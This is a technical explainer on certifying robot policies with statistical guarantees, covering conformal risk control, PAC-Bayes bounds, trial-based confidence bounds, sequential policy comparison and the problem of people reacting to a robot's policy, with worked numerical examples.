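Suppose they use ten of each person's tasks to improve the predictor and the other ten to set the threshold. No scenario appears in both sets, but the predictor has already learned the sorting rules of all 20 people. It will score better in calibration than it would with new customers, so the threshold will be too lax for them. The split would be legitimate if the robot served only these 20 people.

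To make a guarantee that holds for new people, Lee and colleagues assign whole groups to either training or calibration. Splitting 20 people evenly between the two raises the lowest possible error limit from 1/21 (4.8%) to 1/11 (9.1%). At a 15% limit, the cut-off becomes the 187th of 200 scores, so the robot must include the right answer in 93.5% of the calibration scenarios to guarantee 85% for new people. A company that can afford only 20 participants would do better to tune the predictor on simulated users or its own staff and keep all 20 for calibration.

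## Guarantees for new environments without a human partner

Teams that tune on some people and calibrate on others use only part of their sample at each step. Teams whose robots work alone have the same problem when they sample rooms and objects instead of people. They can train and certify a policy on the same environments and accept a looser guarantee, or they can finish the policy first, by any method, and then certify it with a small number of new trials on the real robot.

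Using one sample for both purposes requires engineers to know how each candidate policy would have done in each sampled scenario, which is easier without a human partner. They can run a thousand policies in a simulation of a scanned room. Replaying a recording of a person wouldn't show how each policy would have done, because the person might have responded differently to a different robot.

### PAC-Bayes control

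A policy that engineers choose because it had few collisions in the training rooms probably looks better there than it is, as does the best of RCIP's settings. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) corrects for this with a penalty that grows the more the training data influenced the choice. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Majumdar presented a first version in 2018.

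The method works with probability distributions over policies:

- The *prior* gives each policy a probability before the engineers look at the sampled environments. It can express what they know about the task, or it can treat all policies equally.
- The *posterior* gives each policy a probability after training, and the robot draws its policy at random from it. Despite the name, the engineers don't have to compute it with Bayes' rule.
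- The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a finite list of policies, it is the sum of P(i) ln(P(i)/P₀(i)) over all policies i, where P₀ is the prior and P the posterior.

The KL divergence is 0 if training changes nothing. If the prior gives 148 policies equal weight and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, the KL divergence is ln 148, or about 5.0. If the posterior spreads its weight evenly over half of the policies, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7.

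With N independent environments, the following holds with probability at least 1 − delta:

true risk ≤ training risk + √[(KL + ln(2√N/delta)) / (2N)].

The training risk is the average loss in the sampled environments, for policies drawn from the posterior. The KL term penalizes fitting the policy to those environments. The logarithm accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, and its factor 2√N comes from the proof. Dividing by 2N makes the penalty shrink as the sample grows.

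The inequality holds for whatever posterior the engineers choose after seeing the data, so they can search for the one that minimizes the right-hand side. This discourages overfitting, since a posterior that fits the sample slightly better may increase the KL divergence term by more than it reduces the training risk. A badly chosen prior raises the limit but does not invalidate it, provided the engineers fixed the prior before looking at the data.

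### The price of reusing the data

Suppose the engineers have 400 environments, a KL divergence of 5 and a delta of 0.01. The logarithm is ln(4,000), or 8.3, so the penalty is √(13.3/800), or about 0.13. If the training risk is 10%, they can promise a true risk of at most 23%.

For comparison, suppose the engineers test a finished policy in 400 environments not used in its training. The Hoeffding bound, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, then adds √(ln(1/delta)/(2N)), or about 0.08. The 5-point difference comes from reusing the data. About half of it is due to the KL divergence, and the rest is due to the factor 2√N, which remains even if the posterior equals the prior.

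However, the held-out test needs 400 additional environments. If a team has only 400 in total and tests on half of them, the Hoeffding penalty is 0.11 and the policy trains on only the other 200. Reusing all 400 is then worthwhile if the extra training data lower the true risk by more than about 2 percentage points.

The square-root formula is convenient for training, but a sharper form of the bound gives a lower final limit. This limit is the largest risk q for which the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with the training risk and one with risk q, is at most (KL + ln(2√N/delta))/N. In the example, it is 19% instead of 23%. The exact binomial test also improves on Hoeffding's bound, giving a limit of 14% for 40 failures in 400 held-out environments. The gap between the two uses of the data therefore remains about 5 points.

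### Obstacles, a robot arm and a small drone

In their main simulation, Majumdar and colleagues drive a wheeled robot across a ten-metre square with 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The robot travels at a fixed 2.5 metres per second for five seconds and steers using 20 distance readings. It has 50 steering rules to choose from, all with the same prior probability. The loss is 1 if the robot hits anything and 0 otherwise. The table shows the guaranteed limits at a delta of 0.01 and the collision rates in 100,000 new environments.

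| Training environments | Guaranteed limit on collisions | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The measured rate hardly changes, so the additional environments mostly improve the certificate, not the driving. The first row also shows why the penalty is necessary. With 100 environments, the sharper formula gives 17.8% only if the collision rate in training was below 5%, so reporting the training rate would have understated the true rate by almost half.

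Majumdar and colleagues also replaced the 50 fixed rules with a steering rule that has ten adjustable numbers, which allowed more freedom in training. Again using 100 environments, the measured collision rate fell to 7.5%, but the guaranteed limit rose to 22.4%.

They also trained a neural network to grasp objects from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. With 2,000 training objects, they could guarantee a success rate of 70.6%, and the simulated arm then lifted 82% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the penalty lifted 78%, which suggests that the penalty reduced overfitting. If the robot drew a new policy for each test object, the 1,000 tests alone would guarantee a success rate of at least 79% at the same delta. Fresh tests, when they are practical, therefore give a much better guarantee than reused training data.

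A third experiment used a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone. After training in 1,000 simulated obstacle fields, the guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and the real drone got through 18 of 20 courses in a netted area. Twenty flights are a weak check, since with 18 successes the lower bound on the success rate is only about 72% at 95% confidence. The drone had no obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured, so the flights tested the flight model more than the sensing.

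In all these cases, the guarantee bounds the average risk over the posterior, so it applies to a robot that draws its policy at random from the posterior. A manufacturer who draws one policy and installs it in every robot has no such guarantee for that policy. If the average risk is at most 12%, policies with up to half of the posterior's weight could still have a risk of 24%. Majumdar and colleagues leave guarantees for single policies to future work, but they extend the bound to environments that change after training, which a later section covers.

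### Synthetic environments as a prior

A good prior matters most for neural networks, whose thousands of weights can move a long way during training. Earlier work from the same group set aside some of the real environments to build a prior, which left fewer for the bound. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models and Real-World Data*, build the prior from artificial environments instead:

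1. The engineers write a program that generates simple environments. To train a robot to grasp mugs, for example, it generates hollow cylinders.
2. They generate 50 sets of 50 environments and train one policy on each set.
3. The prior gives each of these 50 policies the same probability.
4. They run all 50 policies in the real environments and choose the posterior that minimises the bound.

Since there are only 50 policies to choose from, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 50, or 3.9, however many weights the network has. All the real environments can also be used to compute the bound. The bound is valid even if the generator is inaccurate, but if the generator's cylinders are too unlike mugs, the policies will do badly on the mugs and the bound will be high.

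In one test, a simulated drone uses a network with about 14,000 weights to fly through a tunnel containing 23 cylinders. The "real" environments are also simulated, but they come from a different distribution than the generator's. With 980 "real" environments, the limit on the expected loss was 20.9%, compared with 29.8% for the method that splits the data. The measured loss was also lower, at 13.8% compared with 19.7%. With 4,480 environments, the limit was 16.8%, compared with 21.5% for the data-splitting method.

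These results are for a generator that puts 30 obstacles in each tunnel. Agarwal and colleagues tried six generators, with 10 to 30 obstacles, and the bounds generally improved as the number of obstacles rose. The generator with the correct number, 23, was not the best, so training in harder tunnels seems to have helped more than matching the real obstacle count. Choosing the best of six bounds requires a correction, which would raise the 20.9% limit by less than one percentage point.

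The drone flies up to 12 short manoeuvres in a row, and its loss is the share it has not completed when it hits something. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 16.8% limit on this loss as a guarantee that the drone will get through at least 83.2% of new environments. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that it will complete at least 83.2% of its manoeuvres on average. A drone that crashed during its twelfth manoeuvre in every tunnel would have a loss of only 8.3%.

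For the mugs, success means lifting the mug by 10 centimetres, so the loss is 0 or 1. With 500 mugs from ShapeNet and the hollow-cylinder generator, the guaranteed success rate was 94.6% (the paper prints a delta of 0.99 for this bound, apparently a slip for 0.01). An earlier method had guaranteed 93% with the same mugs. A real arm then succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. Agarwal and colleagues say this validates the bound, but the 30 attempts used only ten mugs, three times each. Even 30 independent attempts with one failure would show only that the success rate is at least about 85%, at 95% confidence.

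### Certifying a finished policy from real trials

Many robot policies learn by *behaviour cloning*, in which a network copies human demonstrations, often recorded on the real robot. Such a policy can be trained without a simulator, so its developers may have no easy way to run it in thousands of environments. Vincent and colleagues treat the finished policy as a black box and calculate what a few dozen real trials imply about its success rate.

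Clopper-Pearson is slightly more cautious than it needs to be because the number of successes is always whole. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which brings the confidence to exactly 95%. For the ice-pouring robot from the first section, which succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, their lower bound was 64.1%, only slightly higher than the 64.0% from Clopper-Pearson. Because the added number is random, two laboratories with the same results would get slightly different bounds.

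A more useful contribution is a way to calculate how far, on average, such a bound falls below the true success rate. With 50 trials at 95% confidence, the average shortfall is at most 11.8 percentage points, whatever the true rate. Before testing, a team can therefore choose an acceptable average shortfall and calculate how many trials it needs.

The 38 successes came from a table with some unfamiliar objects, none of them red. In demonstrations, the table had held only the red cup of ice. When the team added another red object, the robot succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, for a lower bound of 3.5% on its success rate. A low lower bound alone doesn't prove that a robot is bad, but the matching upper bound is about 17%, which is conclusive for most purposes.

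#### A bound on every score at once

Some tasks call for a score instead of a pass or fail, and an average score can hide a few very bad runs. Vincent and colleagues therefore bound the entire score distribution. For each score x, they take the share of trials that scored x or less and add a margin. With confidence 1 − delta, the true share is below this sum for every x at once. The simplest formula for the margin is

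√(ln(1/delta) / (2n)),

the same as the Hoeffding penalty above. For 40 trials at 95% confidence, it gives 0.194, and the exact calculation that Vincent and colleagues use gives 0.189. If 10% of trials scored below half marks, at most 29% of future runs will do so, and the team can ask the same question about any other score without a further correction.

This bound gives limited protection against rare disasters. Even if all 40 trials went well, it allows up to 19% of future runs to get the lowest possible score. A team that defined one disaster in advance and never saw it in 40 trials could bound its probability at about 7%. Covering all scores at once is worthwhile mainly when the team doesn't yet know which score will matter.

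Vincent and colleagues checked both kinds of bound on five simulated manipulation tasks after changing the colours of objects or backgrounds. They computed 100 bounds of each kind per task, each from 40 runs. Depending on the task, between 90 and 97 of the 100 bounds on the success rate held, close to the intended 95. The colour changes seriously harmed performance in two tasks and had little effect in the other three. For example, a blue cube caused no trouble but a lime-green can did, which would have been hard to predict without a test.

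The same bounds can compare two policies. One comparison used published results for RT-2, a Google model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, and VC-1, an older policy. RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound in all three test settings, so RT-2 was better in each with 95% confidence.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes effort if one policy is obviously better after 20 of 50 trials. But a team using an ordinary test can't stop at the first good result, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, simulated stopping this way with a standard test and found that the test exceeded its 5% error limit. Adding trials after an inconclusive result causes the same problem.

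STEP compares two policies and allows a check after every pair of trials. The team first chooses a maximum number of trials and a delta, the total risk of a false alarm it will accept, which STEP divides evenly among the checks. With a delta of 5% and at most 200 trials per policy, each check may add up to 0.025 percentage points to that risk. Before the experiment, STEP goes through every possible pair of success counts and marks those at which the team may stop and declare a winner. It marks as many as it can while keeping the risk of a false alarm within these limits, whatever success rate two equally good policies might share. If the team never reaches a marked pair, the comparison remains undecided.

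In one hardware test, a two-armed robot folded a towel with an early and a late version of the same policy. The early version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the late one in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the chosen maximum, so more than half the trials were unnecessary. Older sequential tests did about as well here. STEP did better than them in harder comparisons, such as a simulated cube-stacking task in which one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3% of trials. STEP needed 225 trials per policy there, and the older tests needed 329 and 417.

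Policies with similar success rates still take many trials to compare. When two open robot models were tested on putting a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen, Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 trials and OpenVLA in 76. Neither STEP nor the other tests could establish which was better. Snyder and colleagues estimate that if these were the true success rates, a confident decision would require allowing about 500 trials per policy. Many papers claim improvements of this size from a tenth as many trials.

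STEP determines which policy is better but not how often it fails, so it doesn't certify a risk limit. For a team that wants to stop testing once a policy has passed a required success rate, Vincent and colleagues suggest confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid at every check.

### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials cost little, but a simulator may be too easy or too hard for the robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure this bias by repeating each real trial in simulation. Their method, SureSim, then corrects a much larger set of simulated trials:

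estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials.

Suppose the robot averages 0.70 in simulation, and in 60 paired trials its real scores average 0.08 lower than its simulated ones. SureSim then estimates its real average score as 0.62. It also gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, without assuming a bell curve.

The benefit of simulation depends on how well the simulator predicts individual real results. More simulation makes the average simulated score more precise, but not the correction, which still comes from 60 pairs. The correction is more precise than the average real score only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real scores. When real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

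Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on pick-and-place tasks with a Franka arm, using 60 paired evaluations at 90% confidence. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the confidence interval's width from 0.187 to 0.160, and SureSim needed over 25% fewer real evaluations to reach that width than real testing alone. For π0, a general-purpose robot model, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

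In another test of π0, the team left out the most difficult starting position. The robot now succeeded more evenly, and the simulator could no longer predict the remaining differences, with the correlation between simulated and real results falling to −0.05. SureSim therefore did not reduce the number of real trials needed. A team can't know the correlation before running some paired trials, so it should do those before running thousands of simulations.

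The proof also requires the additional simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones, which was not quite true in the experiments. The team had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took the additional ones from an online library after removing those with no real counterpart. If the library objects are easier in simulation than models of the real objects, the estimate will be too high, and this can't be detected from the paired trials. Badithela and colleagues note that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

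### Rooms, objects and starting positions

A guarantee extends to new examples of whatever the engineers sampled. The table shows what they sampled in six of the experiments and what stayed the same in all trials.

| Experiment | One sample | Samples | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance (Majumdar and colleagues) | A simulated field of cylinders | 100 to 10,000 | Size of the field, robot's start and speed |
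| Grasping (Majumdar and colleagues) | A 3D object with random mass and orientation | 2,000 | Simulated arm, table and camera |
| Mugs (Agarwal and colleagues) | A 3D mug in a random position | 500 | Simulated arm, table and camera |
| Ice pouring (Vincent and colleagues) | A starting arrangement | 50 per setting | Robot, cup, sink and room |
| Towel folding (Snyder and colleagues) | A run from one of five starting positions | 50 per policy | Robot, towel and room |
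| Tomato policy (Badithela and colleagues) | A physical object | 60 | Robot, table and five starting positions |

The number of samples can differ greatly from the number of robot runs. Badithela and colleagues ran the tomato policy five times with each object and averaged the scores, so their 60 samples represent 300 runs. Counting objects is right for a claim about new objects, just as a claim about new people requires counting people rather than tasks. Counting camera images or time steps would be even worse than counting runs, because each movement constrains what the robot can do and observe next, as Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*.

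The towel experiment ran each policy 50 times, ten times from each of five starting positions. These runs are good evidence that the later version folds better from those five positions, but for a claim about new positions, the sample size is only five.

No row in the table lists homes or kitchens as the sampled environments. The simulated obstacle fields come closest to sampled rooms, but a random number generator placed the cylinders. To guarantee performance in new kitchens, the makers of the tidying robot would have to sample kitchens, and 50 starting positions in one laboratory kitchen would count as a single sample. Scanning several hundred kitchens for a simulator is probably cheaper than taking a robot to each, and PAC-Bayes control could use the scans for both training and certification. The guarantee would cover only simulated kitchens, so the makers would still need paired trials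 in a random selection of the real ones to measure the simulator's errors.

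## When people react to the robot they were sampled with

People react to what a robot does, so when a scenario includes a human partner, the scenario distribution depends on the robot's policy. A pedestrian who sees a robot stop will usually walk on, but may hesitate or step aside if the robot keeps coming. Engineers who change the policy after collecting their sample therefore also change the distribution they meant to sample. They don't have this problem with a scanned kitchen, which stays the same whichever policy the robot runs, so they can train, change and certify policies on one set of scans. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the problem in *Performative Risk Control* under the name *performativity*. In their example, loan applicants adjust their applications to a bank's approval rule, which changes the data that the bank uses to predict who will default.

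### A corridor with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A delivery robot and a person approach each other in a corridor with room for two lanes. The engineers start with a cautious policy, A, under which the robot stops by the wall until the person has passed. They record 400 people approaching the robot. Of these, 380 walk straight and 20 drift into the robot's lane, which is harmless because the robot is standing still.

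Waiting is slow, so the engineers consider policy B, which keeps the robot moving in its lane. They replay the 400 recordings and find that B would have come too close to a person in 20 of them, or 5%. For a 15% risk limit at delta = 0.01, the exact binomial test allows up to 43 failures, so B passes and the engineers install it.

People now meet a robot that does not stop, and many try to make room for it, but some dodge the wrong way.

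| Person's response | Beside policy A | Beside policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight on | 95% | 60% |
| Steps away from the robot's lane | 0% | 20% |
| Steps into the robot's lane | 5% | 20% |

Write R(A, B) for the expected loss of policy B when people behave as they do beside policy A. The replays estimate R(A, B), which is 5%. The risk in deployment is R(B, B), which is 20%. The two are related by

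R(B, B) = R(A, B) + [R(B, B) − R(A, B)].

Calibration bounds the first term on the right, but the recordings contain no information about the bracket. Two populations could produce the same 400 recordings beside A and still behave differently beside B. B's risk would be 0 if everyone in one population stepped away from a moving robot, and 100% if everyone in the other stepped into its lane. Recording 40,000 independent strangers beside A would only make the 5% more precise.

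For a loss between 0 and 1, the bracket cannot exceed the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Here it is 35 percentage points, because the share of people who walk straight on falls from 95% to 60%. B's risk is therefore at most 40%, but the engineers can't calculate this limit until they have watched people beside B. Reweighting the recordings has the same problem. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes weighting each calibration loss by how much more likely its scenario is in deployment. People who step into the lane are four times as common beside B, and four times 5% gives the correct 20%, but the engineers can't learn that factor from recordings made beside A.

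### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction limits how often a prediction set misses the right answer. A moving robot needs a limit on other losses too, such as how far a person strays from their predicted position. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to the expected value of any loss that never rises as a setting becomes more cautious. For losses between 0 and 1, the engineers choose the least cautious setting for which

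(sum of the n calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha.

The extra 1 stands for the new scenario. The engineers do not know its loss, so they assume the worst possible value. With 400 scenarios and a 15% limit, the calibration losses can add up to at most 59.15. If each loss is 0 or 1, this allows up to 59 failures, which gives the same cut-off as the 341st smallest score in conformal prediction.

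To see why the rule works, suppose the engineers also knew the new scenario's losses and chose the least cautious setting whose average loss over all 401 scenarios was at most alpha. Because the scenarios are exchangeable, each would have the same expected loss at that setting, so the new scenario's expected loss would be at most alpha. Under the actual rule, the engineers assume a loss of 1 for the new scenario, so they choose a setting that is at least as cautious. Extra caution cannot raise the loss, so the rule gives a marginal guarantee that the new scenario's expected loss is at most alpha.

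The method also requires that the most cautious setting keep the loss at or below alpha in every scenario. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to controllers built from written requirements, states this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) drops the requirement that more caution never raises the loss. Its guarantee depends instead on how much the risk changes when one scenario is added to or removed from the calibration set, and it still requires exchangeable scenarios.

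Extra caution can do harm when people react to the robot. In a real corridor, a robot that keeps hesitating may lead people to cut in front of it. A fixed recording can't show this harm because the person's movements don't change in response to the robot, so keeping a larger distance never brings the robot closer to them.

### A planner with an adjustable safety margin

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, use the method to decide how much room a moving robot should leave for people. Their safety constraint is a *control barrier function*, a number h that must not fall below 0. They define it as the squared distance between robot and person, in metres, minus 1, so the robot has to stay at least one metre away. Apart from a small allowance for the time between control steps, the constraint is

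(rate of change of h) + h ≥ 0.

The robot may approach a person, but more slowly the closer it gets. At two metres, h is 3 and the distance may shrink by up to 0.75 metres per second. At one and a half metres the limit is about 0.42 metres per second, and at one metre the robot may not come any closer.

The left-hand side also depends on how the person will move next, which the robot has to predict. The planner therefore requires the predicted value to exceed 0 by at least a set margin. A margin of 1 reduces the permitted closing speed at two metres from 0.75 to 0.5 metres per second. At each step, the planner picks the steering and acceleration that satisfy this constraint and are closest to the output of an ordinary goal-reaching controller.

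For crowds, the predictor is a diffusion model, a kind of generative model that can produce several possible futures for the same situation. Gonzales and colleagues trained it on recordings of real pedestrians. The loss measures how far the prediction error exceeds the margin:

loss = the larger of 0 and |true value − predicted value| − margin.

Conformal risk control finds the smallest margin that keeps the expected loss within the limit, using offline simulations of encounters between modelled people and a robot that follows a nominal policy. A small neural network then learns to predict the right margin from the situation, so the deployed robot can leave more room when a person's movements are hard to predict.

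Gonzales and colleagues use Markov's inequality to turn a limit on the average error into a limit on the probability of an unsafe step. This requires adding alpha/gamma to the margin, where gamma is the permitted probability that the next step is unsafe. With their alpha of 0.01 and a target of 99% safety, gamma is 0.01 and the added term is 1, as large as the whole margin in the example above. Their printed deployment algorithm omits this term. They also write that an alpha of 0.01 should roughly correspond to a gamma of 0.99, which is probably a slip, since their own theorem would then guarantee safety only 1% of the time.

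The theorem covers one step that starts from a safe state. The head-on test lasts eight seconds, or 80 steps. If nothing is known about how the steps depend on each other, 99% safety at each step guarantees only 20% safety for the whole encounter.

#### What the guarantee assumes about the people

Gonzales and colleagues do not assume that their data are exchangeable, since each state of the robot and the person depends on the one before. They use a variant of conformal risk control from Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, which gives each calibration observation a weight fixed in advance. The guarantee becomes

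expected loss ≤ alpha + shift penalty.

The penalty is a weighted sum of total variation distances, multiplied by the range of the loss. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes if one calibration observation swaps places with the new one. For exchangeable data the penalty is 0. Otherwise its true value is usually unknown, as Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge. The safety margin also includes the penalty divided by gamma, so when gamma is 0.01, a penalty of 0.01 adds 1 to the margin.

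Gonzales and colleagues expect the penalty to be small if conditions change gradually, and they give more weight to later time steps. That can help with slow drift, but here every calibration encounter involves the nominal policy, while the deployed robot follows a policy with calibrated margins. Weighting these encounters differently doesn't provide any data on how people react to the deployed policy.

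The weights also reduce the effective sample size. If each observation gets 99% of the weight of the next, as in one of the experiments by Farinhas and colleagues, the weights always add up to less than 99. The allowance for the new observation therefore always exceeds 1% of the largest possible loss, so no amount of data would be enough to certify an alpha of 0.01 for losses between 0 and 1.

The recordings contained no robot, so the pedestrians in them reacted only to one another. The theory allows for a predictor that takes the robot's actions into account, but the predictor in the experiments learned only from pedestrians. It receives the positions and velocities of everyone in the scene, so it can at best treat the robot as another pedestrian. In the head-on test, the simulated person follows a noisy path towards a goal and passes on the left or the right at random.

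#### Results in simulation

Gonzales and colleagues compared their adaptive margin with three alternatives: the same safety constraint without a margin, a single fixed margin calibrated on the whole encounter, and MPPI, a planner that samples many possible movements but has no formal guarantee. They ran the crowd test 500 times, in five arrangements of start and goal, and the head-on test 100 times.

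| Method | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: constraint violations | Crowd: goal reached | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: constraint violations | Head-on: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| No margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| MPPI | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

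The adaptive margin reduced collisions in the crowd from 194 to 15 in 500 runs, a difference far too large to be chance. This is good evidence that a margin that depends on the situation works well against these simulated people, but it is not evidence that the 99% guarantee holds. Gonzales and colleagues report that the robot did not quite reach that level, which they attribute to errors in the network that predicts the margin. They also say that their methods will perform worse if the distribution shifts after deployment.

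### Calibrating the final policy again

The most direct remedy is to finish the policy, freeze it and record new people reacting to the robot as it runs that policy. The calibration scenarios then come from the distribution that the deployed policy induces, and the ordinary guarantees apply. In the corridor, 400 new encounters with policy B would produce about 80 failures, a rate of 20%, and the engineers would see that B does not meet the 15% limit.

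If B fails the test, the engineers have to change it and test the new policy on a new sample. They also have to divide delta among the attempts, as with RCIP's starting points. With five attempts and an overall delta of 0.01, a policy passes only if it fails in at most 39 of 400 encounters, instead of 43, and the engineers may need up to 2,000 encounters. The people in these tests also meet the robot before anyone knows whether it is safe. A supervisor beside the robot reduces the danger, but people may behave differently when one is present.

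Simulated people avoid this danger. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, recalibrate while the robot is moving:

1. The software plans a route as if its predictions of people's movements were perfect.
2. It simulates a crowd that reacts to this route, many times and with random goals.
3. It measures the prediction errors and calculates how much room the robot should leave at each future time step.
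4. It plans a new route with that much room and returns to the simulation, until the route stops changing or the software reaches a set number of rounds.

The calibration data now contain reactions to the robot, but they come from ORCA, an algorithm that calculates collision-avoiding velocities for everyone in the crowd, and someone looking at a phone does not behave like that. The last simulated crowd also reacted to the second-to-last route, so if the routes are still changing when the software stops, the robot follows a route that has not been calibrated. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only after the routes have converged, which they may never do.

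### Small updates with a bound on people's reactions

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a guarantee for each new policy before anyone has met it. Their planner keeps a car outside a tube around a pedestrian's predicted path. An encounter's score is the largest distance, at any time, between the predicted and the actual position. In each round, the engineers run the current plan many times and find a radius q that covers enough of the recorded paths. They then enlarge it for the next plan:

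next radius = q + sensitivity × change of plan.

The change of plan is measured by the largest change in any of the car's control inputs. The sensitivity is the furthest the path of a pedestrian with the same intentions can move per unit of that change. If the new plan can move any path by at most 0.3 metres, it can raise any score by at most 0.3 metres, so adding 0.3 metres to the tube covers at least as many encounters as before. This method is *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, with the policy update as the adversary.

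The theorem gives a calibration-conditional guarantee. With probability at least 1 − delta over the encounters recorded under the old plan, the new plan keeps the required distance in a fraction of at least 1 − alpha of new encounters. The guarantee requires the first plan to be safe and the planner to find a new plan that stays outside the enlarged tube.

There is a circular dependency, because the change of plan depends on the next radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve it by assuming a limit on how much the plan changes per metre of radius. Multiplied by the sensitivity, this limit gives a number kappa, the furthest a pedestrian's path can move per metre of change in the radius. If q is smaller than the current radius, then

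next radius = (q + kappa × current radius) / (1 + kappa).

If the current radius is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and kappa is 0.5, the next radius is 1.2 metres, which is q plus half of the 0.8-metre reduction from 2 metres to 1.2. If q is larger than the current radius, a similar formula enlarges the tube, provided kappa is below 1. The proof that the radius eventually settles requires kappa to be below one third.

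#### Two simulated tests

In the first test, a simulated car pushes a pedestrian off course as it approaches, and the predictor is designed to ignore this effect. Each round has 1,000 encounters, with alpha at 10% and delta at 5%. The radius shrank from a cautious starting value to about 0.78 metres, and the tube contained the pedestrian's path at least as often as guaranteed. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated in each round without enlarging the radius, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. Two methods that calibrated only once also had coverage near zero, with radii of about 0.54 metres.

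In the second test, one drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and to about 1.02 after five. Recalibration without the enlargement would have cut it to 1.31 immediately. No drone collided under any of the methods, because the other five had learned to avoid collisions, so the test does not show that the enlargement prevents accidents. Kappa was 0.6, too high for the convergence proof, although the radius did settle. The planner used the largest of five radii, one for each of the other drones. If each radius covers its drone 90% of the time, the theory guarantees only 50% coverage for all five at once.

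#### What the bound costs

The guarantee applies to one update at a time. Over 20 updates, the 5% chances of a bad calibration set add up to 100%, so nothing guarantees that all 20 plans were safe. The method also needs a lot of data. The RCIP hardware tests took 72 seconds per scenario, and at that rate one round of 1,000 encounters would take 20 hours.

The sensitivity is harder to obtain. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for it, but the value grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. For their own simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a sensitivity of about 190, assuming that the car never comes closer than 0.8 metres. By that figure, a change of 0.1 metres per second in the car's speed could move the pedestrian by 19 metres in five seconds, although the simulated car can never push the pedestrian faster than one metre per second. The researchers suggest estimating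 the sensitivity from data instead, which adds another probability of error to the guarantee.

A real pedestrian may not have a finite sensitivity. Someone at a kerb either crosses or waits, and a slightly slower car can change that decision and move the person's path by several metres. Li and colleagues allow for such jumps by assuming a limit on how fast the distribution of losses changes across the whole population. Individuals may then switch decisions abruptly, as long as few do so at the same setting.

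Their method starts from a setting with no risk and makes it bolder in rounds. In each round, the engineers record new people under the current setting and choose the boldest new setting for which

average loss on the recordings + sampling allowance + guard × increase in boldness ≤ alpha.

The guard is the engineers' estimate of how fast people's reactions can raise the risk. If it is high enough, with probability at least 1 − delta every setting used along the way stays within the risk limit.

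Suppose boldness in the corridor runs from 0 for policy A to 1 for policy B, and the replayed loss and people's behaviour both change linearly with it. The risk from people's reactions then rises by at most 0.15 per unit of boldness, and careful engineers might choose a guard of 0.3. With 400 people per round and delta = 0.01 divided among ten rounds, the sampling allowance uses almost 10 of the 15 percentage points. The first update can then go only 15% of the way from A to B.

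Li and colleagues tested the method on credit scoring, with 2,000 applicants per round and a formula for how applicants react. The risk stayed within its limit when the guard was high enough, and sometimes even when it was too low. Nobody can tell from recordings under the current setting alone whether the guard is high enough, so for a robot, people would have to set it using judgement or earlier experience with similar machines.

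### Worst-case margins

Engineers can avoid recording people and estimating their reactions by assuming that people may do anything physically possible. If nobody in the corridor moves faster than 1.5 metres per second, then after two seconds a person can be anywhere within three metres of where they started. A robot that stays out of that area is safe from contact however people respond to it. But in a corridor two metres wide, the area covers the whole width, so the robot has to stop and wait, as it does under policy A.

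Even a fixed margin much smaller than a worst-case margin can hurt a robot's performance. In tests by Gonzales and colleagues, the robot with the fixed margin usually failed to reach its goal. In the crowd, it also collided more often than the robot with the adaptive margin, possibly because a robot that holds back spends longer among moving people.

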